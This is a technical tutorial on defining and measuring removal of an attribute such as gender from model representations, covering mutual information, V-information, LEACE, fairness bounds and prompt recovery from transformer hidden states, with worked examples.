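# Information-theoretic and computationally bounded definitions of removing an attribute

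## What it means to say an attribute has been removed

A machine-learning model usually converts a text or an image into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and works from that. The vector usually holds more information than the task needs. For example, a simple program can often predict a person's gender from the vector a language model computes for their biography, even if the system was built only to predict their occupation. Concept erasure means editing such vectors to remove one property, such as gender or race, while changing the rest as little as possible. Much of the demand for it comes from concerns about fairness, since an employer may not want a screening tool to use gender. Interpretability researchers also use erasure to test whether a model relies on a property, by removing the property and observing how the model's behaviour changes.

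Biographies have become a standard test case. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The first sentence of each biography names the person's occupation, and the task is to predict that occupation from the rest of the text. The 28 occupations range in frequency from professor (118,400 biographies) to rapper (1,406). The researchers inferred a binary gender label from the pronouns and acknowledge that such a label erases people who do not fit it.

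They also tried deleting first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms", but this did not work very well. On a sample with equal numbers of women and men in each of 21 occupations, where random guessing would be right half the time, a logistic regression on the remaining words still predicted gender with 65.5% accuracy, and a neural network reached 68.2%. Some of this accuracy came from words such as "husband" and "mother", and so many other words correlate with gender that deleting them all was not feasible.

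Later work therefore edits the vectors instead of the words. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) ran the biographies through BERT, a language model from Google, and took one vector per biography from its last layer. They then shifted the vectors by the smallest amount needed to make the average vector for women equal the average vector for men. After this edit, a logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance, a result the paper equates with "perfect erasure". The accuracy of a classifier that predicts profession fell only slightly, from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their true profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

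When Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier on the edited vectors, the gap went back up to 0.158. This is consistent with the chance-level result for gender, because the edit equalised the averages for women and men only over the whole dataset, while the gap compares them within a profession. But it suggests that "gender has been removed" needs a more exact meaning before anyone can say whether it is true.

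Some vocabulary helps. The *attribute*, A, is the property to remove, here gender. The *representation*, X, is the vector the model computes, here BERT's, and the *edited representation*, R, is what is left after the removal step. Y stands for the label of the task, here profession. An *observer* is anyone or anything that tries to predict A from R. It could be an outsider who has obtained the vectors, or the next layer of the same model, which training may have tuned to exploit gender without anyone intending it. A *probe* is an observer that a researcher builds as a test: a classifier trained on examples of R with known values of A, which the researcher then scores on other examples. The logistic regression that failed to find gender in the BERT vectors was a probe. (Many papers write Z for the attribute.)

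### Entropy, log loss and mutual information

The usual measure of how much R reveals about A comes from information theory, which began with the study of messages sent over noisy channels by Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. A very small example is enough to show how it works. Suppose A is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and R is a copy of A that comes out wrong 10% of the time. MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, describes the same arrangement as a faulty disk drive that flips each bit with probability f; here f is 0.1. The four possible combinations have these probabilities:

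| | R = 0 | R = 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| A = 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

In the column for R = 1, A is 1 in 90% of cases (0.45 out of 0.50), and in the column for R = 0, A is 0 equally often. An observer's best guess is therefore that A equals R, which is right 90% of the time.

Accuracy alone can mislead. In the test portion of Bias in Bios, 14.6% of the surgeons are women, so an observer who calls every surgeon a man is right 85.4% of the time without looking at any vectors. Accuracy also doesn't reflect how confident each prediction was. Researchers therefore often use *log loss*. The observer states a probability for each possible value of A and receives a penalty of −log₂ q bits, where q is the probability it gave to the true value. If A has two values, an observer who gives each a probability of 50% receives a penalty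 of exactly 1 bit every time.

In the noisy-copy example, an observer who puts 90% on whatever R shows pays 0.152 bits when R is correct and 3.32 bits when it is wrong. The average is

0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 0.469 bits.

Overconfidence raises the average loss. An observer who puts 99% on the value of R loses almost nothing nine times out of ten but 6.64 bits the tenth time, for an average of about 0.68 bits. The average loss is lowest when the observer puts 90% on the value of R, which matches how often that value is right.

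*Entropy* is the name for that best possible average. Without access to R, the observer knows only how common each value of A is. If the value 1 has probability p, the lowest average log loss is

H(A) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

which comes to 1 bit for a balanced attribute and about 0.60 bits for gender among the surgeons. The lowest average log loss for an observer who does see R is the *conditional entropy*, H(A|R), which the calculation above put at 0.469 bits. *Mutual information* is the difference between the two:

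I(R;A) = H(A) − H(A|R) ≈ 1 − 0.469 ≈ 0.53 bits.

An accuracy of 90% amounts to only about half of the available bit because the observer cannot tell which tenth of the copies are wrong, and so must treat every copy as uncertain. The mutual information would be the full 1 bit with no flips, and zero with flips half the time, since every cell of the table would then hold 0.25 and R would be statistically independent of A. Between these extremes it falls quickly. The 65.5% accuracy that a logistic regression achieved on the scrubbed biographies corresponds to only about 0.07 bits, assuming its errors fell evenly on women and men. Even that much information gives anyone who screens thousands of people a measurable advantage over guessing.

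Mutual information assumes unlimited computation, which is harmless in the disk-drive example but much less so elsewhere. H(A|R) is the log loss of the best forecast that exists, whether or not anyone could compute it. Anyone can read the best forecast off a two-by-two table, but with a vector of hundreds of numbers, it might be a rule that nobody has found or one that would take centuries to run. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, regard this assumption as unrealistic and replace it with an explicit list of the prediction rules an observer may use.

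### Kinds of observer

Three kinds of prediction rule are common in work on erasure. A *linear* observer multiplies each number in the vector by a fixed weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a score s. If the vectors had only two coordinates, each would be a point on a page, and the observer could only draw one straight line across the page and predict one value of A on each side.

A *log-linear* observer turns linear scores into probabilities. For an attribute with two values it uses the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so a score of zero gives a probability of 50% and a large positive score gives one near 100%. For more than two values it uses a softmax, which computes one score per value, exponentiates each and divides by the total. This is ordinary logistic regression, the default probe in much of the literature. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel,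 Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that a classifier with a softmax over several classes can sometimes recover information that a linear classifier cannot.

A *neural-network* observer computes many linear scores, applies a simple non-linear function to each, and computes further linear scores from the results. A common function replaces negative numbers with zero. The network's boundaries can bend, so it can detect patterns that no single straight line would separate.

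One class of observers *contains* another if every rule in the smaller class is also available in the larger. Networks contain linear observers. Any linear score s equals max(s, 0) − max(−s, 0), and a network can compute each term with one internal unit, so two units reproduce the linear rule exactly. The best network therefore never has a higher expected log loss than the best linear observer. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that enlarging the class never raises the lowest achievable loss. The largest class contains every possible rule, and its lowest achievable loss is H(A|R), so mutual information is the measure that applies to an observer with no restrictions.

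These statements are about the *best* rule in a class, but a network trained on a particular sample may learn a much worse one. So if a probe fails, either no rule in the class works or training did not find one that does.

### Removed from whom

The word "removed" does not specify which observer can no longer recover the attribute. This omission goes back to fair representation learning, where the goal is to produce vectors that a classifier can use to make decisions without regard to race or gender. Researchers often trained the model against an adversary, a classifier that tried to recover the attribute A, and took the adversary's failure as evidence that A was absent.

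An experiment on word vectors shows how that inference can fail. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to distinguish words with a strong male association from words with a strong female one, and it reached 100% accuracy. They then deleted the direction the classifier had used from the vectors, trained a new classifier on what remained, and repeated the process for 35 rounds. At the end, a linear classifier scored 49.3%, no better than chance, but a neural network with one hidden layer scored 85.0% on the same vectors. Another non-linear method, a support vector machine with a radial kernel, stayed at chance, so a researcher using only that probe would have concluded that non-linear classifiers could not recover gender either. Ravfogel and colleagues had expected the network to succeed, because they designed the method only against linear classifiers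 and defined its success relative to a stated class of them.

The BERT result needs the same qualification. He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that equal averages prevent linear probes from recovering the attribute but do not make R independent of A, so a neural network may still recover it. Whether that matters depends on who will see the vectors. A company that feeds them only into its own profession classifier knows what kind of model it has to hide the attribute from. The paper studies a harder case, in which a hospital shares edited vectors of chest X-rays so that others can train models to detect a collapsed lung. The vectors should hide whether the patient had a chest tube, because that would reveal past invasive treatment. A participating hospital could train a model on its own patients, whose records it holds, and apply it to everybody else's vectors,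 and the hospital that released the data cannot control what kind of model it uses.

Recent work has not settled on one meaning of removal. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, aim for protection against all adversaries and say that existing methods fall short of it. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, likewise try to make the whole distribution of edited vectors the same for each group, which is a much stronger requirement than matching the averages. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, write that earlier non-linear methods leave it unclear whether the attribute is "removed or merely harder to recover".

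Making an attribute harder to recover can be very valuable, as encryption shows. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because an observer with infinite computing power could decrypt them, but an analyst without the key may learn nothing useful. Whether the messages contain the plans depends on which of three standards one applies.

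The strictest standard is I(R;A) = 0, which means that no observer, even with unlimited computation, can predict A better with R than without it. The encrypted messages fail this standard. A second standard requires only that no observer in a chosen class, such as all linear classifiers, predicts A better with R. Researchers measure any such improvement with V-information, a restricted form of mutual information. The third standard, from cryptography, is that no efficient observer, meaning one whose computation stays within feasible limits, gains more than a negligible advantage from R. Well-encrypted messages are designed to meet this standard.

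## Removal from every observer: zero mutual information

Take one possible value r of the edited representation and compare two observers. One knows how common each value of A is among people with R = r, and the other knows only how common it is overall. The second observer's average log loss is never lower, and it is strictly higher whenever the odds at r differ from the overall odds, for the same reason that misplaced confidence was costly on the noisy copy. I(R;A) is the average of this difference over all values of r. An average of numbers that are never negative can be zero only if every one of them is zero, so I(R;A) = 0 means that

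P(A = a | R = r) = P(A = a)

for every a and every r that can occur. This is the definition of statistical independence. Bayes' rule turns it into an equivalent condition, P(R = r | A = a) = P(R = r), which means that R has the same distribution in every group.

If R has zero mutual information with an attribute, no rule can predict the attribute from R more accurately than always guessing its most common value. If R were independent of gender among the surgeons in Bias in Bios, for example, no amount of computation could improve on the 85.4% accuracy of always guessing "man".

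The equal averages that LEACE produces do not guarantee zero mutual information. Suppose R is 0 for every woman and either −1 or +1, with equal probability, for every man. Both averages are 0, but anyone who looks at R can tell the groups apart, and if there are as many women as men, I(R;A) is the full 1 bit.

### Later decisions inherit the guarantee

Usually somebody computes a decision D from R, such as whether to interview a candidate. The *data processing inequality* guarantees that D carries no more information about A than R does. The proof splits the information that R and D jointly carry about A in two ways:

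I(R,D;A) = I(R;A) + I(D;A|R)
I(R,D;A) = I(D;A) + I(R;A|D)

I(D;A|R) is the information D adds about A for an observer who already has R. It is zero because D is computed from R alone, perhaps with some unrelated random numbers. Setting the two lines equal therefore gives I(D;A) = I(R;A) − I(R;A|D). Since I(R;A|D) is never negative, I(D;A) ≤ I(R;A).

The noisy copy from the disk-drive example illustrates the inequality. It carried 0.53 bits about A. Copying it again, also with 10% errors, gives a version that is wrong 18% of the time and carries only 0.32 bits. No processing of the second copy alone can recover the lost information.

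If R carries no information about A, neither does a decision D based only on R. *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (2019) uses this argument to prove that every such decision satisfies *demographic parity*, meaning that it favours each group at the same rate. The proof also covers parts of an attribute, because if A is the combination of race and gender, an R that is independent of A is also independent of each one. The converse is false, since R can be independent of race and of gender separately and still reveal information about the combination.

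The guarantee is attractive when the person who edits the data does not control its use. *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) describes a credit bureau that cleans the data, a bank that decides on loans and a regulator that oversees both. The paper points out that a bank interested only in profit might deliberately demonstrate fairness with a weak classifier, which misses group membership that a stronger one would detect. A bound on I(R;A) prevents this because it applies to every classifier the bank could build.

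### Small leaks

Exact independence is rare in practice, so it matters how much harm a small leak can do. The *total variation distance* d between two groups is the largest difference that any yes/no rule applied to R can produce in the rates at which the groups receive a yes. By definition, d is also the worst possible violation of demographic parity. If the two groups are equally common, the best possible accuracy at guessing A from R is ½ + d/2.

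For a balanced A, the mutual information is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another) between each group's distribution and the even mixture of the two. Pinsker's inequality puts each divergence, in nats, at no less than twice the square of the total variation distance to the mixture. That distance is d/2, so I ≥ 2(d/2)² = d²/2, and therefore

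d ≤ √(2I), with I in nats (1 bit is about 0.693 nats).

A leak of 0.01 bits is 0.00693 nats, which gives d ≤ 0.118. No observer can then guess A with more than about 56% accuracy, and for any yes/no decision, the rate of "yes" can differ between the groups by at most about 12 percentage points. McNamara and colleagues get the same 12 points from a different bound, stated in terms of H(A|R). *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (Gupta and colleagues, 2021) also uses mutual information to limit the parity gap of any algorithm that relies only on the representation.

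These limits get weaker when one group is small. If a fraction p of people belong to it, the same derivation gives d ≤ √(I / (2p(1 − p))). A leak of 0.01 bits then allows a gap of up to 17 points for gender among the surgeons, and up to 59 points for an attribute that 1% of people have. The formula from McNamara and colleagues is of little use for unbalanced groups, because for the surgeons it allows a gap of 83 points even when the leak is zero.

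Mutual information is also an average over people, so it can be low even when R fully reveals the attribute for a few of them. Suppose R states the gender of a randomly chosen 1% of people and is blank for everyone else. If the attribute is balanced, the mutual information is exactly 0.01 bits, even though that 1% has no protection. An employer could use R to interview only the people R identifies as men. The parity gap would be only one percentage point (1% of men against 0% of women), but everyone interviewed would be a man. McNamara and colleagues therefore bound the ratio of the two selection rates separately, and their bound depends on the most revealing value of R instead of the average.

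### An invertible edit removes nothing

The data processing inequality also implies that reversible edits remove nothing by this standard. If someone can compute X from R, the inequality applies in both directions, so I(R;A) = I(X;A). Rotating or rescaling the vectors therefore leaves the mutual information unchanged, however scrambled the result looks.

A decoder-only transformer, the design behind most chatbots, reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector, called a *hidden state*, at each token. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the model's initial parameters come from a continuous random distribution, as they normally do, then with probability one every possible prompt up to the maximum length gives a different hidden state at its last token. This remains true after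 any finite number of ordinary training steps. Researchers had often assumed that different prompts could end in the same hidden state, because many of the model's internal operations discard information when applied to arbitrary vectors.

The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the model's parameters. The model's components are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so this function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. The proof rules out the first case by constructing one choice of parameters that gives the prompts different vectors. Randomly initialized parameters therefore have zero probability of landing in the zero set. That probability stays zero after each training step, because a step cannot map a region with volume into a set with none. The result can fail if someone deliberately gives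 two tokens the same embedding, and it assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers.

The experiments suggest that rounding rarely matters. The researchers compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts on each of several models and found no collisions. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the closest pair was 0.620 apart, and the threshold for a collision was one millionth. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the prompt by trying candidate tokens at each position until the hidden state matches. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts exactly, taking an average of 28 seconds each.

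*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) observes that there are only finitely many prompts of a given length, while hidden states live in a continuous space with many dimensions, so there is plenty of room to give each prompt a distinct hidden state. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that transformers are not invertible over all possible input vectors, but they are when the inputs are restricted to actual text.

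A hidden state therefore has exactly as much mutual information with A as the prompt does. If a prompt reveals its author's gender, no layer of the model removes that information, even if the model never uses it. Deleting one direction from the hidden states probably doesn't remove it either. Two different vectors become identical after the deletion only if they differed exactly along the deleted direction, and with finitely many prompts, almost no direction meets that condition. In exact arithmetic, then, a linear edit that prevents every linear classifier from predicting A will typically leave I(R;A) unchanged.

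Recovering the information in practice can be much harder. The algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues needs the hidden states at every position, and they leave efficient recovery from the last one alone to future work. *Rep2Text* (2025) studies how much of a text a trained decoder can recover from a single last-token vector. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that injectivity guarantees that there is only one correct answer, and that the difficulty lies in computing it. Mutual information does not measure that difficulty, so Nikolaou and colleagues can argue that a company storing hidden states is in effect storing its users' text.

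### Destroying only the attribute

To reach zero mutual information, an edit has to merge vectors from different groups or add noise. A small amount of noise is not enough, because the prompt-recovery algorithm still succeeds if the noise at each position is less than half the smallest distance between the vectors of competing tokens. The noise also has to be tailored to the attribute. If every vector gets noise from the same Gaussian distribution, groups whose distributions differed before will still differ, however heavy the noise, so the mutual information stays above zero.

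For example, suppose X records two fair coin flips in order and A is the number of heads. We want an R that carries no information about A but as much as possible about X. If R is a deterministic function of X, it can't carry any information about X either. Only one outcome, tails-tails, has zero heads, so R takes a single value when A = 0. R must have the same distribution for every value of A, so it always takes that value.

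A randomised rule does better. Let R be 0 for heads-tails and 1 for tails-heads, with a new coin toss choosing R when both flips match. R is now 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the number of heads, so I(R;A) = 0. When the flips differ, which happens half the time, R identifies which one came up heads, so it retains half a bit about X on average. X contains 2 bits and the number of heads accounts for 1.5 of them, so half a bit is the most R can retain while I(R;A) = 0.

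The same construction works for gender. Let R have two slots, one for a woman's vector and one for a man's. The person's real vector goes in the slot for their gender, and the other slot holds the vector of a randomly drawn person of the other gender. The pair has the same distribution for women and men, so it reveals nothing about gender. But R still contains the original vector, and anyone who learns the person's gender from another source can tell which slot holds it.

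This recipe requires either knowing A when editing or having an X that determines it. Otherwise, it may be impossible to keep any information from X. Suppose X is only the first flip and A is still the number of heads in both. The first flip must be tails if A is 0 and heads if A is 2. An R built from X must have the same distribution in those two cases, so it can't depend on X.

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, give the general limit. They define perfect erasure as I(R;A) = 0 and prove that the retained information can then be no more than

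I(R;X) ≤ H(X|A),

the uncertainty about the vector that remains once A is known. The proof is short. For any R,

I(R;X) = I(R;A) + I(R;X|A) − I(R;A|X).

Perfect erasure makes the first term on the right zero. The last term is zero because the eraser takes only X as input. The remaining term, I(R;X|A), cannot exceed H(X|A).

The paper assumes that the eraser works from X alone, that A, X and R each have finitely many possible values, that there are more possible vectors than attribute values, and that no vector occurs in more than one group. The last assumption is strong because it means X determines A exactly. It also makes the cap look high, because H(X|A) then equals H(X) − H(A), so perfect erasure of a balanced binary attribute need remove only 1 bit in principle.

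But the cap limits how many bits R can keep, regardless of whether they are useful. For example, four equally likely vectors might represent a female nurse, a female surgeon, a male nurse and a male surgeon. Merging the two nurses into one value and the two surgeons into another removes gender and keeps 1 bit, the maximum. Merging the female nurse with the male surgeon, and the female surgeon with the male nurse, also removes gender and keeps 1 bit. But this second R doesn't help predict profession unless the observer knows the person's gender.

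Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues show how to reach the cap with a fixed rule when the groups' distributions are permutations of each other, with the same list of probabilities attached to different vectors. The rule maps each group one-to-one onto a shared set of outputs. For other distributions they use a randomised map and state that the cap is out of reach. No fixed rule can reach it in those cases, but a randomised rule sometimes can. In the coin puzzle, which satisfies all of the paper's assumptions and has groups of different sizes, the randomised rule keeps the full H(X|A) of half a bit.

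On synthetic three-dimensional data, their method removed the attribute and reached the cap when the distributions matched. Linear methods, including LEACE, kept more information about X but left much of the attribute recoverable, while two earlier non-linear methods removed the attribute but also lost much of the other information. The guarantee is weaker for real embeddings because the method needs each group's exact distribution, which the researchers had to estimate from samples. They removed gender from word vectors and religion from embeddings of online comments, and report better privacy than earlier methods at similar usefulness. They measured privacy with a trained classifier, so the results are evidence only about that kind of observer.

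### The cost in accuracy

Even ideal erasure limits accuracy when the task is related to A. Suppose that 30% of one group and 70% of another qualify for a loan. If R is independent of A, any decision based on R approves the same share s of both groups. The error rate is then at least |s − 0.3| in the first group and at least |0.7 − s| in the second, so the two rates add up to at least 0.4 for any s.

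Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that, under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates must sum to at least the difference between their base rates. Suppose 30% of the first group and 70% of the second are qualified. Approving 50% of each group could give both a 20% error rate. Approving 30% of each could give perfect decisions for the first group and a 40% error rate for the second. If the second group made up only a tenth of applicants, the overall error rate would then be 4%, and a company that looked only at overall accuracy might not notice that all the errors fell on the second group.

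Leaking a little information about the attribute slightly lowers the minimum error. Zhao and Gordon show that the error rates sum to at least the base-rate difference minus the parity gap. With 0.01 bits of leakage and balanced groups, the parity gap is at most 0.12, so the error rates in the loan example still sum to at least 0.28. Log loss has a similar lower bound. In *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020) show that it is at least the base-rate difference times H(A). For equally sized groups in the loan example, that is 0.4 bits per person, even if a perfect classifier exists for the original data.

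Zhao and Gordon also trained networks on the Adult dataset, drawn from the 1994 US Census, to predict who earned at least $50,000 a year. In the dataset, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women did. They trained a second network to recover gender from the first network's representation, and penalised the first when the second succeeded.

| Weight on hiding gender | Sum of error rates | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
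| None | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 1 | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.360 | 0.028 |

Going from no penalty to a weight of 5 closed over four fifths of the parity gap and added only 0.020 to the sum of errors. The last step added 0.065 and hardly changed the gap. All of these sums are well above the theoretical lower bound, which is only about 0.17 in the last row, so the theorem accounts for little of the error in this experiment. Income is hard to predict from census data anyway, and training against an adversary is an imprecise way to hide gender.

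Whether the error floor represents real mistakes depends on the labels. If past discrimination shaped who was recorded as qualified, some of the "errors" may be corrections of biased labels. McNamara and colleagues mention biased past decisions as a reason to prefer parity measures, which do not depend on those decisions.

### Side information

The guarantee covers observers who have R and nothing else that bears on A. Let A and K be independent fair bits, and let R = A XOR K, which is 0 if the two bits match and 1 if they differ. R is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever A is, so I(R;A) = 0. An observer who also knows K can recover A with certainty, so I(R;A|K) = 1 bit. If K is a secret key, this is the simplest case of what cryptographers call perfect secrecy, but if K is stored in the same spreadsheet as R, anyone with the spreadsheet can compute A.

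The second way of merging nurses and surgeons had this structure, with profession as K. That example was contrived, but *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He et al.) proves that some leakage of this kind is unavoidable when the task label Y is associated with A. Any R that is independent of A and still useful for predicting Y must reveal something about A to an observer who knows Y. The paper calls this *conditional leakage*.

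In the loan example, suppose a score computed from R approves 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones in both groups, so that it reveals nothing about the group beyond what qualification does. It then approves 31% of the group in which 30% qualify and 59% of the group in which 70% qualify, so R is not independent of A. If the score treats equally qualified people the same in both groups, the overall approval rates can be equal only if it approves qualified and unqualified applicants equally often, which makes it useless. A useful score that is independent of the group must therefore treat equally qualified people from the two groups differently, and somebody who knows who is qualified can use that difference to infer something about group membership.

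He and colleagues measured conditional leakage in the chest X-ray case, where Y is a collapsed lung and A is a chest tube. They used 19,237 images from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. Tubes treat collapsed lungs, so the two are strongly associated. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. The researchers fitted LEACE on one set of patients, trained attackers on a second set and tested them on a third. The attackers were logistic regressions and small neural networks, and some also received the diagnosis.

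They scored the results by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. The table gives the results for RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays. TC-LEACE is their own variant, which equalises the averages separately for patients with a collapsed lung and patients without one.

| AUROC | Original vectors | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
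|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube, from the vector alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, an attacker could still predict tube status among patients with the same diagnosis, where the diagnosis is no help, with an AUROC of 0.771. An auditor who looked only at scores across all patients could wrongly conclude that the vectors add nothing to the diagnosis, because the diagnosis alone reaches 0.886 and an attacker with only the vector does worse. In photographs of faces, LEACE also left between 91.5% and 97.3% of the original conditional leakage across 85 pairs of attributes and four image models.

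These experiments tested linear erasers, and neural networks could still detect the tube without the diagnosis, so none of the edited vectors came close to I(R;A) = 0. The results therefore don't measure how much a perfect eraser would leak, and the proof shows only that the amount is above zero. The hospital data also include only 34 images per test set that show a tube but no collapsed lung.

TC-LEACE recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers lost under LEACE, with about the same conditional leakage. It does this by leaving in place whatever the diagnosis reveals about tubes, so an attacker with only the vector does better against TC-LEACE (0.857) than against LEACE (0.804). This extra exposure matters little if the hospital's recipients already have the diagnoses, but it is a real loss if the diagnoses are confidential too.

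## Removal from a stated class of observers: V-information and guardedness

Xu and colleagues define *V-information*, which some papers call usable information. Like mutual information, it is the log loss without R minus the log loss with R, but computed using only the rules in a class V that the analyst chooses in advance.

### From a class of rules to a number of bits

A prediction rule f takes a value r of the representation and returns f[r], which gives a probability for each value of A. The comparison also requires a prediction from an observer without the representation, so every rule accepts an empty input, ∅, and returns probabilities f[∅]. The class V, or *predictive family*, is a set of such rules. For log-linear observers, it contains one rule for each choice of weights and constants.

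The *V-entropy* of A is the lowest average log loss that the rules in V allow without R, and the *conditional V-entropy* is the lowest they allow with R:

H_V(A) = inf E[−log₂ f[∅](A)]
H_V(A|R) = inf E[−log₂ f[R](A)]

Here "inf" (infimum) means the lowest value that the rules in V reach or come arbitrarily close to. The second possibility matters when a straight line separates two groups perfectly. Larger and larger weights then bring the loss of a logistic regression ever closer to zero, but no choice of weights makes it exactly zero. V-information is the difference between the two entropies:

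I_V(R→A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A|R).

On the noisy copy with 10% errors, a log-linear observer can make the best possible forecast. With a weight of 4.39 and a constant of −2.20, it assigns A = 1 a probability of 90% when R is 1 and 10% when R is 0. The V-information therefore equals the mutual information, 0.53 bits.

In the earlier example, with women at 0 and men at −1 or +1, the mutual information is 1 bit but the log-linear V-information is zero. Any weight that raises the probability of "man" at +1 lowers it at −1, and the log loss rises more at −1 than it falls at +1. For example, a weight of 1 with no constant gives an average loss of 1.09 bits, while an observer who ignores R loses only 1 bit. No other weight does better than ignoring R.

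Xu and colleagues place one condition on V, called *optional ignorance*, which requires that an observer who receives R be free to ignore it. Formally, if a rule in V can output a probability distribution, V must also contain a rule that outputs that distribution for every input, including ∅. Log-linear observers meet the condition because they can set every weight to zero and adjust the constants.

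Without this condition, V-information can be negative. Suppose V contains a single rule, which assigns 50% probability to each value of A when R is missing and 99% to the value matching R when R is present. If R is a copy of A that is wrong at random half the time, it is independent of A. The rule's average log loss is then 1 bit without R and 3.33 bits with it, so the V-information is −2.33 bits.

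### Two familiar special cases

If V contains every possible rule, V-information equals mutual information. For a given r, the expected log loss of f[r] is the entropy of A given R = r plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities to f[r]. An unrestricted observer can choose the true probabilities at every r, which makes the divergence zero, so the lowest expected loss over all r is H(A|R).

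The other case concerns numerical attributes such as age. Let each rule predict a normal distribution whose mean is a linear function of R and whose variance is always ½. The log loss in nats is then the squared error plus a constant, and V-information is the reduction in mean squared error that a linear regression achieves. This equals the variance of A times the coefficient of determination, the share of the variance that the regression explains. (Statisticians write that share as R², where R is a correlation and has nothing to do with the representation.)

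*When Does Text Inform?* (2026), a study of forecasting from time series and text, uses the version without the variance factor. It measures the V-information that text adds as the share of variance explained by the series and text together minus the share explained by the series alone.

The variance factor can make the V-information misleading. Suppose A has variance 10, A and R are jointly normal, and R explains half of the variance. The V-information is 5 nats, but the mutual information is only 0.35 nats. The rules all have a fixed variance of ½, so an observer without R is badly overconfident, and much of the apparent value of R comes from reducing the loss due to that overconfidence.

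### Basic properties

V-information is never negative, because optional ignorance lets an observer who has R make any prediction that was available without it. It is zero whenever R and A are independent. In that case, the prediction at each r has the same expected loss as a constant prediction with the same probabilities, and optional ignorance makes that constant prediction available without R. V-information can also be zero when R and A are dependent, as in the example with women at 0 and men at ±1, where R determined A.

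I_V(R→A) can differ from I_V(A→R). In the same example, a log-linear observer can predict R from A, treating R as a variable with three possible values, by putting nearly all the probability on 0 for a woman and splitting it evenly between −1 and +1 for a man. This reduces the loss from 1.5 bits to 0.5, so I_V(A→R) is 1 bit while I_V(R→A) is zero. Mutual information is 1 bit in both directions. Xu and colleagues connect this asymmetry to the functions used in cryptography that are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

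### When a larger class has less information

V-information is the V-entropy of the attribute without the representation minus its V-entropy given the representation. Enlarging V never raises either entropy, but it lowers V-information if the first falls by more than the second.

For the same noisy copy, suppose the class contains only rules that assign probabilities of 90% and 10%. One rule puts 90% on the value of R, and each of the other two ignores R and always puts 90% on one fixed value of A. Without R, the observer must put 90% on one of two equally likely values, for an average loss of 1.74 bits. With R, the loss is 0.47 bits. The V-information is 1.27 bits, which is more than the mutual information and more than the 1 bit of uncertainty in A. Adding a rule that always gives 50% to each value lowers the loss without R to 1 bit and leaves the loss with R unchanged, so the V-information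 drops to 0.53 bits even though the class is larger.

Ravfogel and colleagues base one of their theorems about log-linear classifiers on a class like this, in which rules can output only two probabilities, δ and 1 − δ.

The problem goes away if every class under comparison contains all constant predictions, as ordinary log-linear models and neural networks effectively do. H_V(A) then equals the ordinary entropy H(A) for all of them, and only the second term can change. A slightly weaker condition is enough, as Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, point out: both classes must be able to model the overall frequencies of the label. V-information then never falls when the class grows. Because the class of all rules contains every other class,

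I_V(R→A) ≤ I(R;A).

The bound also lets V-information serve as a lower limit on mutual information. If a logistic regression achieves 0.2 bits, the mutual information is at least 0.2 bits. A low value doesn't imply that the mutual information is low, because a more complicated rule might achieve more.

The choice of class also affects whether two representations count as equivalent. For example, a rule that can only rotate vectors will not match a set of vectors to a stretched copy of itself, but a general linear rule will. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) studies equivalence with the same measure.

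### Processing can create V-information

The data processing inequality does not hold for V-information. If an observer replaces R with its absolute value in the example above, every woman is at 0 and every man is at 1. The log-linear V-information then rises from zero to 1 bit, although the mutual information is 1 bit both before and after.

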